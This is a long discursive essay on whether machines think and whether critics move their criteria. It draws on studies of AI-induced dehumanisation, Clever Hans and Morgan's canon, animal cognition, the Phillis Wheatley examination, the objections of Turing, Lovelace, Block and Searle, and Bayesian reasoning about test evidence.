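There is a reasonable defence of adding authenticity as a condition for creativity. While only people wrote poems, every original and effective poem came from someone with a life to draw on, so nobody needed to list authenticity separately. Hofstadter had similarly assumed that superb chess would require general intelligence, until Deep Blue played it without general intelligence. Applying the new condition to people tests this defence. A brilliant advertising jingle is original and effective, but hardly authentic if its writer despises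 the product. A researcher who applies the condition fairly would have to say that the writer isn't creative, and one who makes an exception for her is probably using the condition to exclude machines. The dispute is about creativity, though, and someone on either side could still say that the machine had thought.

### Machines that seem to have feelings

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that participants thought a little less of other people after encountering a machine that seemed to have feelings. This suggests that people do not always defend human distinctiveness, since a defensive reaction would have been to insist more strongly on the depth of human feeling.

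In the first study, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing to music or running an obstacle course. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. They were also somewhat more supportive of plans to give factory workers meal-replacement shakes instead of meals, to house staff in tiny capsule rooms, and to track warehouse workers with wristbands. Their support averaged 3.04 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.64 in the other group.

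Another study compared three imaginary programs: one that gave therapy and responded to subtle emotions, one that made medical diagnoses, and one that only summarised questionnaires. A total of 651 people read about the programs and then rated how far they saw people in general as, for instance, mechanical and cold, or lacking self-restraint. The table gives the average ratings on seven-point scales.

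| Program | Its agency | Its experience | Dehumanisation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 4.05 | 2.13 | 3.12 |
| Diagnosis | 3.81 | 1.55 | 2.92 |
| Questionnaire summaries | 3.36 | 1.44 | 2.86 |

The diagnosis program scored higher for agency than the questionnaire program, but only the therapy program lowered people's opinion of humans. Kim and McGill explain this as assimilation. Once a machine seems humanlike enough to be grouped with humans, people see the two categories as more alike, so they think more of the machine and less of humans.

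Their second study supports this explanation. They again used the dancing robot and the obstacle course, but told some participants that the robot could also see in infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. These powers meant the robot no longer seemed comparable to a person, and the effect reversed. Of these participants, those who had seen the robot dance dehumanised others less than those who had seen it on the obstacle course did. The results didn't change when Kim and McGill controlled for how threatening the robot seemed.

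These findings conflict with Santoro and Monin's less than they seem to. An article on the AI revolution may present AI as a rival with different strengths, which highlights its contrast with humans, whereas a program that comforts people encourages readers to group it with friends or therapists. Different machines could then change people's view of humanity in opposite directions, which one general drive to keep humans special wouldn't do.

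The effects on people are small, however, and the link to behaviour is uncertain. In the fourth study, 280 people read an article saying that AI was either good or bad at emotions. They rated AI and an average person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully developed human). Those who read that AI was good at emotions gave it an average of 41 and the person 78, while the other group gave 27 and 83. The participants then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card that they might win. In the first group, 65 per cent chose Amazon, compared with 52 per cent in the second. Kim and McGill interpret this to mean that the first group cared less about the workers, but an article praising AI could also have made people view a technology company more favourably.

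People attributed at least as much agency to the therapy program, whose description was about emotions, as to the program that made difficult diagnoses. Like the figures for "thought" in Gray and colleagues' study, this suggests that people don't sharply separate agency from emotion. They may be more willing to say that a machine thinks if it sounds sympathetic than if it gives correct answers.

### Telling people how the machine works

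Marvin Minsky and Joseph Weizenbaum expected that people would stop seeing a program as intelligent once it was explained to them. Two of the experiments above come close to testing this, though neither was designed to.

In Kim and McGill's fourth study, the unfavourable article said that AI's responses are "algorithmically generated and lack genuine emotional understanding". People who read it rated AI 2.94 for mind on a seven-point scale, while those who read the favourable article rated it 3.82, a fairly large difference. But the unfavourable article also said that AI often makes mistakes about emotions, and this claim, rather than the remark about algorithms, may have lowered the ratings.

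Xu and colleagues' third experiment, with 330 people, kept the achievements more nearly constant. All of them read about the same general advances in robotics. Some then read that the robots' behaviour was enough to show humanlike agency, and others that it wasn't, because the mechanisms behind it are fundamentally different from those in humans. The second group agreed much less that the line between humans and machines is blurring, averaging 4.02 out of 7 against the first group's 5.66. However, Xu and colleagues didn't ask how much agency people now thought robots had.

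In both cases, the text stated the conclusion as well as the mechanism. Being told that something is an algorithm and therefore doesn't understand is different from learning how it works and deciding for oneself, as Weizenbaum's readers could do because he gave them the actual rules.

A better experiment would show everyone the same impressive conversation with a program. One group would then read an accurate account of how the program produces its replies, with no comment on what this implies, and another would read an equally long text about the company that made it. Everyone would then rate separately whether the program plans, understands, thinks and feels. The experiment should also vary what the explanation reveals. People have good reason to think less of a program when they learn that it swaps "my" for "your", as ELIZA did, but learning that it builds an internal picture of an Othello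 board is, if anything, a reason to think more of it. If both explanations lowered the ratings equally, people would be reacting to the fact that they had been given an explanation, whatever it revealed, as Minsky thought.

The experiment also needs a human case. Some participants could read a conversation with a person, followed by an account of the nerve cells and chemistry behind the replies. If that account had no effect while an equally detailed account of a machine did, people would be applying a rule to machines that they don't apply to each other.

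### Asking the same people twice

None of these experiments had people name a criterion for thinking, showed them a machine that met it, and then asked them for their criterion again. That would be the most direct way to find out how often people change their criteria and whether they do so for good reasons.

Researchers would first ask people for their criterion for machine thought, and whether meeting it would be enough for them to say that a machine thinks. They would then select the people who had named something machines can already do. There should be many of them, because machines have learned so much so quickly that few people can have kept up.

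A few weeks later, one group would watch a machine do exactly what they had asked for. A second group would watch it do something equally impressive that they hadn't asked for. A third would answer the questions again without a demonstration, to show how much people's answers vary without one. All three groups would say whether the machine thinks and whether their original criterion was a good one.

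Some people in the first group would probably drop their criterion. To test whether they had learned anything that justified this, the researchers should tell half of the group how the machine did the task and the other half only that it succeeded. People who drop the criterion after learning that the machine used a trick may be correcting a mistake, as Hofstadter did about chess, but those who know only that it succeeded don't have that justification.

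The same method would work on people who already believe that machines think. Researchers could ask them what failure would change their minds, show them a machine failing that way, and count how many decide the test was unfair.

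## Comparison with animals and with people denied credit for thinking

Larry Tesler's guess about human pride covered animals as well as machines. If he was right, the reluctance to say that machines think is part of an older habit. Scientists who study animals did run into that habit first, but they had also learned to be wary of crediting animals with thought, partly because of a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

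### Clever Hans and Morgan's canon

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof the right number of times. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tried questioners who didn't know the answer, or whom Hans couldn't see, and Hans mostly failed. People who knew the answer made tiny movements when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped when he saw these movements. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) points out that Hans's owner gave the cues without being aware of them.

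A person who keeps getting sums right is almost certainly calculating, so the audience judged the horse Hans by the same test. He passed it by reading faces and posture, and watching him do more sums would never have exposed the mistake. The best argument for strict criteria is that an unfamiliar kind of creature may succeed in an unfamiliar way, and only an experiment designed to separate the possible explanations can show which is right.

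In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published a rule, now called Morgan's canon, against explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. George Romanes, an earlier researcher, had studied animals by imagining what he would do in their place, according to *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026). That method could mislead someone watching Morgan's dog, which opened a gate as if it understood latches. The dog had first lifted the latch with its head by accident and then learned to repeat what worked.

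Most scientists now read Morgan's canon as a preference for simple explanations, though the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes Morgan's warning that a simple explanation need not be true. The philosopher Cameron Buckner distinguishes two versions of the canon. Under the strong version, scientists should assume that a lower process is at work until it is ruled out. Under the weak version, which Buckner adopts in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, they should suspend judgment while explanations by lower and higher processes both fit the evidence. The case of Clever Hans supports the weak version. Before Pfungst's tests, a careful observer could have said that nobody yet knew how Hans got his answers, but had no grounds for saying that he definitely couldn't count. Similarly, the claim that we can't tell whether a computer is thinking is easier to defend than the claim that it isn't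 really thinking.

### Tools, signs and rolling balls

In 1949 the anthropologist Kenneth Oakley published *Man the Tool-Maker*. In 1960 Jane Goodall saw wild chimpanzees in Tanzania strip the leaves from twigs and use the twigs to fish termites out of a mound. Her mentor, Louis Leakey, responded that scientists would have to redefine tools, redefine man or accept chimpanzees as human.

After chimpanzees were found to make tools, anthropologists who wanted a trait unique to humans were right to look for another. They would have been evasive only if they had concluded that toolmaking had never required thought. As in Santoro and Monin's experiments, the criterion for being human changed while the criterion for thinking stayed the same.

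The ape language projects are a less clear case of changing criteria than they first appear. In the late 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee named Washoe more than a hundred signs from American Sign Language, and critics replied that language needs grammar as well as words. This demand wasn't new, since the linguist Noam Chomsky had put grammar at the centre of language in 1957. Herbert Terrace then trained another chimpanzee, Nim, hoping to show that an ape could make sentences. When he studied the video recordings, he found that Nim was often repeating signs his teachers had just made. Terrace gave up his claim for much the same reason that Pfungst rejected Hans's arithmetic.

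In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro argues that people often admit that an animal, a machine or a despised person has done something impressive and then dismiss it as imitation. One animal he thinks was treated unfairly is the New Caledonian crow, which makes hooked tools, bends wire into hooks and uses one tool to fetch another. He says doubters attributed these feats first to instinct, then to conditioning, then to a specialised adaptation, and that scientists took decades to accept that crows reason about causes.

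He doesn't say who the doubters were, so it is unclear whether any of them abandoned a criterion they had held. Some of the doubt was a response to evidence. A captive crow called Betty became famous in 2002 for bending a straight wire to hook food, apparently in a flash of insight. In 2016 biologists reported that crows of her species often bend twigs when they make tools, so she may have been applying an old habit to a new material.

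Bumblebees are a better example for Gilestro, because the experiment was designed to test whether they were just copying. In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues gave bees sugar water for rolling a small ball to the centre of a platform. Some bees first watched a trained bee do it, some saw the ball moved by a hidden magnet, and some had no demonstration. Those that had watched another bee learned best. The trained bee had always moved the farthest of three balls, because the other two were stuck down. When all three balls were loose, the bees that had watched tended to roll the nearest one, even if it was a different colour.

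A bee that merely copied would have gone to the far ball. The observing bees, with brains of about a million nerve cells, seem to have learned what the task was for and found an easier way to do it. A sceptic can still say that the bees learned from the demonstration only that a ball in the middle means sugar, and then used the first ball they reached. Even on that explanation, which assumes much less than insight, the bees learned a result rather than a set of movements. Gilestro, who studies insect minds and acknowledges a professional stake in the matter, says that critics have met each such finding by insisting that insects are reflexive.

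### Anthropodenial and anthropofabulation

The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for refusing in advance to credit animals with humanlike mental traits. In *Assessing Frans de Waal's Assessment of Animal Intelligence*, Smits says that de Waal accused scientists and philosophers of moving the goalposts to keep humans special. Smits thinks that de Waal replaced one dogma with another.

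The accusation fits some people who talk about machines, such as the listeners to Turing's 1952 broadcast who held that thinking was a divine gift to humans alone. But de Waal also argued that if two related species act alike in similar circumstances, the simplest view is that they have similar motives. Humans and chimpanzees inherited much of their brains from the same ancestors, so producing the same behaviour in a different way would take extra evolutionary changes. This argument supports crediting animals with humanlike minds, but no machine is related to us, so it gives no reason to think that a machine that behaves as we do has a mind like ours.

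Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" means basing the criteria for a mental ability on an exaggerated picture of what humans can do. His main example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see, want or believe. Chimpanzees have had some success at taking account of what a rival can see, but they have mostly failed when the task is to cooperate. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli denies that their success amounts to theory of mind, which he thinks requires abstract reasoning about mental states in all sorts of situations. Yet he concedes that people don't reason like this most of the time.

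The experiments can be unfair too. Buckner cites a review by Christophe Boesch, who found that researchers had compared captive chimpanzees, who were dealing with another species, to children, who were dealing with their own and sometimes had a parent nearby. Buckner's remedy comes from David Hume, who wrote that any explanation of a mental operation common to people and animals should apply to both. In practice, this means being as suspicious of the human results as of the animal ones.

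Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, applied the idea to neural networks. One criticism of these networks is that they need far too much data. AlphaGo trained on about 160,000 human games and over 100 million games against versions of itself, whereas Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner answers that people also learn from many more examples than most people assume. He may be right, but a ratio of 2,000 to one is still good evidence that AlphaGo learned Go differently from people, though much weaker evidence that it wasn't thinking about Go once it had learned.

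Anthropofabulation fairly describes the 1960 demand that a machine prove Fermat's last theorem before anyone called it a thinker, but the term doesn't fit critics who ask only that machines be as reliable as ordinary people on easy tasks.

### Phillis Wheatley

Gilestro uses the poet Phillis Wheatley to show that people have denied other people credit for thinking, as they now deny it to machines. Slave traders took Wheatley from West Africa to Boston in 1761, when she was about seven. She learned English, was publishing poems by about 14, and in 1773 became the first African American to publish a book of poetry. In Gilestro's account, Boston printers refused her poems because they didn't believe an African woman had written them. Eighteen prominent men, including the governor, then questioned her on the classics and signed a statement that the poems were hers.

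The historian David Waldstreicher says of this examination of Phillis Wheatley, "That never happened", in the National Constitution Center's *The Odyssey of Phillis Wheatley* (2023). The critic Henry Louis Gates made the scene famous, but in *Phillis Wheatley on Trial* (2003) he admitted that the details were lost and that he had often imagined them. The signed statement says only that "some of the best Judges" had examined her. Bell (2011), in *The Endorsement of Phillis Wheatley*, points out that an advertisement for her poems had mentioned such an examination months earlier, so the judges were evidently not the signers.

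Wheatley may have organised the statement herself. Brooks (2010), in *Our Phillis, Ourselves*, quotes a Boston merchant who wrote that she "had a paper drawn up & signd". Brooks argues that Wheatley or a helper collected the signatures around a town meeting on 28 October 1772. The merchant also gives a different account of the printers, saying that Wheatley took her manuscript back from them because her friends expected a London edition to earn more. Brooks places the disbelief in London, where a ship's captain couldn't sell the poems because nobody believed that a Black author had written them.

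A test did take place that October. Thomas Wooldridge, a British official, doubted that the poems were hers and asked her to write about the Earl of Dartmouth. According to a newspaper, she was busy and told him to come back in the morning, when she wrote the poem in front of him. *I asked if she could write on any Subject* (Bell, 2011) reprints the letter in which Wooldridge said that he "could hardly believe my own Eyes". Waldstreicher suspects that she had already started a poem to Dartmouth, since he had just become the minister for the colonies. Either way, the test changed a sceptic's mind, which counts against Gilestro's claim that her contemporaries had ruled out in advance anything she could do, at least as a claim about all of them.

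Thomas Jefferson fits Gilestro's description better. In Query XIV of his *Notes on the State of Virginia*, he wrote that religion had produced Wheatley "but it could not produce a poet", and called her poems beneath criticism without discussing a line of them. He claimed to have an open mind, and put forward the inferiority of Black people "as a suspicion only" that would need many observations to confirm. But he dismissed the comparison with Roman slaves, who had excelled in art and science under harsher conditions, because they were white.

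Wheatley was a person, and the people who doubted her because she was African wronged her, but this implies nothing about machines. Gilestro agrees, and says he is comparing only the form of the arguments. But the form of an argument can't show who is right. Pfungst also accepted that a performance was real while denying that it showed what it seemed to show, and he was correct. Wheatley's doubters had ample reason to expect that a human being could write poetry and needed a racial theory to think otherwise, while someone who meets a new kind of machine has no such reason at the start.

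### Learning from human writing

Animals are closer to machines in this respect, because what they can do really is an open question. But most animals have never learned to act like people. If a chimpanzee puts an arm around another that has just lost a fight, it didn't learn to do so from human writing, and shared feelings are a good explanation. A language model that writes "I'm so sorry for your loss" has trained on many examples of people writing just that. It would probably produce the sentence whether or not it felt or understood anything, so the sentence is little evidence either way.

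The animals that misled people most had learned from them, Hans by watching his questioners and Nim by watching his teachers. Language models learn from far more human behaviour than either did, and companies then train them further in how to present themselves. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists safety training, instructions and access to tools among what can change a model's apparent psychology, and concludes that psychologists can't simply give models tests designed for humans.

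Gilestro objects that nobody holds an education against a person. Critics of Wheatley took her reading as a sign that she had merely absorbed other people's work, though every poet learns from other poets. The objection is a good reply to the claim that learning from text rules out thought. But it doesn't restore the value of a machine's likeness to people as evidence of thought, because we already know that education usually gives people understanding as well as the right words.

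The weakness is also greater for some outputs than others. Training on text explains much of why a chatbot sounds sad, but much less of how a model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

Some researchers want to judge machines by something other than their output. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that models built very unlike human minds can match human behaviour closely, and proposes asking whether they do so under human constraints, such as limited memory and having to learn as they go. This is sensible for scientists who want a model of how people think, but it would be too narrow as a criterion for thinking in general, since a crow's brain is also organised very differently from ours.

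### Testing machines as psychologists test animals

Voudouris and colleagues accept that machines are profoundly different from humans, and think AI researchers should therefore borrow from comparative psychology, which compares the minds of different species. Comparative psychologists have spent a century designing experiments for subjects that may succeed or fail for different reasons than humans would.

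Tests can make an animal or a machine seem less capable than it is, or more capable. In early studies, researchers hid a treat in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the treat there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often searched in the wrong place, so the researchers concluded that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container itself had distracted the dogs, and they did well on other tests. Language models similarly seemed unable to add large numbers, partly because a common number such as "100" may reach them as a single token. They did much better when researchers reduced that problem. Image-recognition networks, by contrast, seemed to see objects as people do, but their accuracy collapsed when researchers made changes to the images that were too slight for a person to notice.

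Morgan's canon is harder to apply to machines. Psychologists often call learning by association a lower process because it is so widespread among animals, but machines have no family tree on which to rank their abilities. A survey of more than 200 comparative psychologists also suggests that they don't read the canon as dividing association from cognition, so they would give little support to someone who invoked it to say that a model is "only" finding statistical associations. The canon still supports a more modest rule that if a model is known to memorise answers and exploit accidental clues, researchers should rule those out before crediting it with anything more.

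Researchers can test language models with almost the same control Pfungst used with Hans, a questioner who does not know the answer. Open problems in mathematics already meet this condition. A model that solves one cannot have picked up the answer from the questioner's cues, as Hans did, though this does not show whether the model understood the proof it wrote.

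## Philosophical arguments, and why no test has settled the question

Pfungst could show that the horse Hans didn't do arithmetic because everyone agreed on what doing arithmetic involves. Philosophers don't agree on what thinking involves, and several argue that no performance, however well controlled, could be enough to show that something thinks.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes the claim that good conversation is evidence of thought from the claim that it is logically sufficient for thought, so that nothing could pass the test without thinking. Most of the famous objections are to the second claim. A philosopher can accept all of them and still treat a pass as good evidence, just as a doctor relies on a blood test that is occasionally wrong.

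### Lovelace's objection

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She said it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people know how to order it to do. Turing (1950) gave several answers to this, some much better than others.

Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace was describing the machine she knew and hadn't ruled out one that learns. Some people said that a machine can never do anything really new, and he replied that nobody can be certain their original work didn't grow from a seed that a teacher planted. He answered the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise by saying that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated carelessly.

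Turing's reply about surprise is weak, because even a pocket calculator surprises anyone who has guessed a product wrongly. He expected his critics to say that such surprise reflects no credit on the machine. But he was right that people tend to assume that knowing the rules means knowing everything that follows from them. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that returned one sixteen-figure number when given another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one.

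His best answer was a proposal to build a machine that resembled a child's mind and then teach it. He noted that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside. Engineers who train language models are in roughly the same position. Nobody at OpenAI knew how to order a model to disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture. A critic can still say that the engineers ordered the training, but parents and schools also arrange a child's education, and we don't credit them with all the child's later ideas.

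If someone argues that machines can't think because they never produce anything new, a machine that did produce something new would count against that argument. If they then drop the criterion, others can fairly ask why. The objections of Jefferson, Block and Searle, by contrast, don't commit them to treating any particular performance as evidence against their view.

### The argument from consciousness

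In 1949 the British brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". It would also have to know that it had written the sonnet, enjoy its successes and grieve when its valves failed. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. Instead of arguing about this, he wrote, people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

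Turing suspected that Jefferson would accept an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner suggests "a spring day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine replies that people mean a typical winter's day.

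A good language model could now hold that conversation, but Jefferson would not have to be convinced by it. Turing offered him a choice between accepting the test and doubting that other people have minds, and he could have refused both. Each of us knows that our own thinking comes with feelings. Other people have brains, bodies and childhoods much like ours, so we have reason to expect the same of them, whatever they say in conversation. John Searle (1980) makes a similar point about apes and dogs in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. We credit them with minds partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and partly because we can see that they are made of similar stuff to us.

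Other people are like us, which is a good reason to be more confident that they think than that machines do. This likeness doesn't settle whether something thinks if it behaves as we do but has a very different body.

Turing also noticed that explaining how a machine could do something rarely impresses people who have said that it can't, because they think that any mechanical method must be "really rather base". He compared the search for the mind to peeling an onion. Each time we can explain a function of the brain mechanically, we decide that it isn't the real mind and strip it off. Perhaps we eventually reach the real mind, or perhaps we reach a skin with nothing inside it, in which case the whole mind is mechanical. If so, the AI effect rests on a mistake, because a function can be mechanical and still be part of the mind.

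### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that would pass the Turing test without any intelligence. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number, and keep those in which one side always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge answers, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every clever remark beforehand.

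He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He still thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians who behaved like us but processed information differently. He objects only to a machine that echoes somebody else's intelligence, and he would object to a person doing the same. Someone could play two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The moves would be brilliant, but they wouldn't be evidence that the person was good at chess.

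An obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. He cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's test might contain a hundred such sentences, so there would be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

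The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts Block's point in principle but thinks it makes almost no practical difference. In his example, a boy who coughs and stays in bed may be faking a cold, because a cold has a hidden cause, but someone who has just chatted for an hour in perfect Italian can't be faking fluency. Block's machine shows that intelligence is at least slightly like a cold, since something could have every outward sign of intelligence without being intelligent. Shieber answers that a proper test can rule out such fakes with only a tiny chance of error.

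Suppose that a machine can respond sensibly to at most half of all possible prompts, and that a judge picks *k* prompts at random. The chance that the machine gets more than three quarters of them right is less than e^(−k/16). That limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 prompts and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000, so luck can't explain a long run of success. Memory can't explain it either, because the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, argues that a machine relying on memorized conversations could pass only a test too short to count as a Turing test. Even on generous assumptions about storage density, a memory the size of the universe could hold only enough conversations for a test of about 37 seconds.

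Real judges don't pick prompts at random, however. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, they mostly made small talk. Block had already suggested that a much smaller machine, with some stored conversations and tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as most people. Shieber's argument therefore supports a long and varied test better than the five-minute tests researchers have run.

Language models are also very unlike Block's machine. Gilestro points out that Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, whereas its training text took up perhaps 4 to 15 terabytes. The model has no room for all the text it learned from, let alone for every possible conversation, though it may still have memorised particular passages and test answers.

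Block says only that an intelligent machine would need a certain "richness" of information processing, and he admits that he can't say much about what this is. But people who share his view can learn from studies of what happens inside a model, because they want a kind of evidence that a conversation doesn't provide.

### Searle's Chinese room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside are giving him stories and questions about them, or that his replies are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand any of the Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is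 never enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle's immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, and the program is asked whether he ate it. But Searle meant his argument to apply to any program, however capable.

The best-known answer is the systems reply. The man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the notes and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds by having the man memorise everything and do all the work in his head. The man now contains the whole system, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Some defenders say that he then contains two systems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the English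 one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the other knows only that one squiggle follows another. He says that insisting it must understand Chinese because it gives the right answers assumes what is in dispute.

Searle is right that the systems reply doesn't prove that the system understands anything. But his response assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing going on inside him does either. Gilestro objects that no individual nerve cell understands English, so we can't infer from a part's lack of understanding that the whole lacks it too.

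Picturing a man with a rulebook also makes the program seem much simpler than it would have to be. A language model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token. At one step a second, the man would need more than 4,000 years to produce one short word. This is a reason to distrust our feeling that obviously nothing in the room could understand, though it doesn't show that the system does.

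Searle considers other replies too. If the room controls a robot with a television camera, he says, the camera's signals are just more meaningless symbols to the man. If the program simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, the man could do the same job by opening and closing valves in a huge system of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Searle accepts that machines can think, because he regards people as machines that do. He thinks that understanding depends on the physical powers of the brain, and that whether other materials could have those powers is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis can work without chlorophyll. Chemists can measure the products of photosynthesis, but it is hard to see what experiment would test for understanding, since Searle doesn't accept good answers as proof of it.

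It would be unfair to accuse Searle of changing his criteria, because he stated them decades before there were impressive chatbots. In 1980 he wrote that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind as long as we knew nothing more about it. But we would withdraw the credit, he wrote, on finding that it ran on a formal program. Jefferson and Block never offered to accept a good conversation as proof either. Their arguments may be wrong, or their criteria impossible to check, but none of the three has gone back on what he said.

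### Is it only a question of words?

Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), asked what all games have in common. Chess has a winner, but a child throwing a ball against a wall doesn't win anything, and patience has only one player. He found no feature that all games share, only overlapping similarities, like those between members of a family. "Thinking" may well be a word like this, since it covers daydreaming, doing sums, weighing up a job offer and regretting a remark. If so, a machine could resemble a thinking person in some ways and not in others, and we couldn't tell from the word's meaning whether the resemblance was close enough. Wittgenstein also denied that "a machine surely can't think" is an empirical statement. He wrote that we describe only human beings, and things like them, as thinking.

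In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave the name "open texture" to the fact that the rules for using a word don't cover cases that nobody foresaw. We know what a cat is, but we wouldn't know what to call an animal that looked like a cat and then grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead. Similarly, people who learned the word "think" in 1940 learned no rule for a machine that proves theorems but never feels hunger. Some critics who add a condition after encountering such a machine may therefore be setting a criterion for the first time, rather than replacing one they had.

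The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1984 that the question of whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, while Russian uses the same verb for swimmers and for ships. These differences in usage have no bearing on what submarines do. Dijkstra's comparison is only partly fair, because people who disagree about whether submarines swim still agree about what submarines do, whereas those who disagree about whether a language model thinks often also disagree about what is going on inside it.

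In a 1964 paper on robots, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a robot whose internal states were related to one another in the same way as a person's mental states. He argued that we would have to decide, rather than discover, whether to call it conscious. He preferred to call it conscious, and thought that refusing because of what its body was made of would be as silly as discriminating by skin colour. Pain is a difficulty for his view, because a damaged robot either feels pain or doesn't, and most people would say that our decision about a word can't change that.

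Critics told Searle that whether something understands is often a matter for decision. He agreed, but replied that he needed only clear cases. He said that he understood English well, German rather badly and Chinese not at all, and that his car and his adding machine understood nothing. His reply is convincing for the adding machine, but language models are harder because people disagree about whether they are a clear case of understanding or of its absence.

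In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers proposed a way to find out how much of a dispute is about words. The two sides stop using the disputed word and try to state something they still disagree about. If they can't, the dispute was purely verbal. In the dispute over whether machines think, they would have to give up "intelligent" and "understand" as well as "think", or they would carry on the same argument with those words. Several questions would remain even then.

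| Question that remains | What could help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Can the machine cope with problems unlike those it trained on? | New problems whose answers nobody has published |
| Does it use an internal model of what it describes, or a shortcut? | Studies of its internal activity, such as those on Othello and New York taxi routes |
| Do its words refer to things in the world? | Partly experiments, and partly a theory of what reference requires |
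| Does it feel anything? | Nobody has a test that all sides accept |
| Does anyone owe it anything, and can we blame it? | Moral argument, which depends partly on whether it feels |

So the dispute about whether machines think is several disputes, and they are not only about what the word "think" means. Two people who both say that machines don't think could disagree about every question in the table.

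Dropping a disputed word helps clarify a public debate from January 2026, described in Kurier's *Kann KI denken?* (Can AI think?). The philosopher Tim Crane argued that artificial general intelligence is impossible in principle, because every program needs a defined goal and general intelligence has none. Simon Rippon replied that engineers now train systems through feedback instead of programming each step, and that we need only recognise intelligent behaviour, not define it. Without the word "intelligence", they would still disagree about whether such training can produce a machine that can do any kind of task, which experience could settle. They might also disagree about whether such a machine would be doing what people do. Crane warned against looking only at behaviour, while Rippon pointed out that much of human intelligence is unconscious too.

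### Why the same evidence convinces some people and not others

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, helps to explain why people draw different conclusions from the same test. It says that

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a thinker passes ÷ chance that a non-thinker passes).

Suppose someone gives a 0.05 probability that a certain machine thinks, or odds of 1 to 19. If the machine passes a test that a thinker would be four times as likely to pass as a non-thinker, the odds rise to 4 to 19, a probability of about 0.17. After it passes three independent tests of this kind, they are 64 to 19, or about 0.77. The table compares this person with someone who starts at 0.5, and with someone who starts at 0.05 but believes that a mere imitation would pass just as often as a thinker.

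| Independent passes | Starts at 0.05 | Starts at 0.5 | Starts at 0.05, but expects an imitation to pass as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

People who start with very different estimates move closer together if they agree about how much a pass shows. Even someone who starts at one in a million would reach roughly even odds after ten passes. But someone who expects an imitation to pass as often as a machine that thinks stays at 0.05 however many tests the machine passes. That expectation can be reasonable rather than stubborn, since Searle's argument, if it works, supports it. To change such a person's mind, one has to show that an imitation would sometimes fail, or find another kind of evidence.

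Turing thought that most people had formed their starting probability, or prior, from the thousands of machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one purpose and useless for anything else. He compared these people to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. A low prior was reasonable for someone who knew only the machines of 1950, but it should have risen as people saw more versatile ones.

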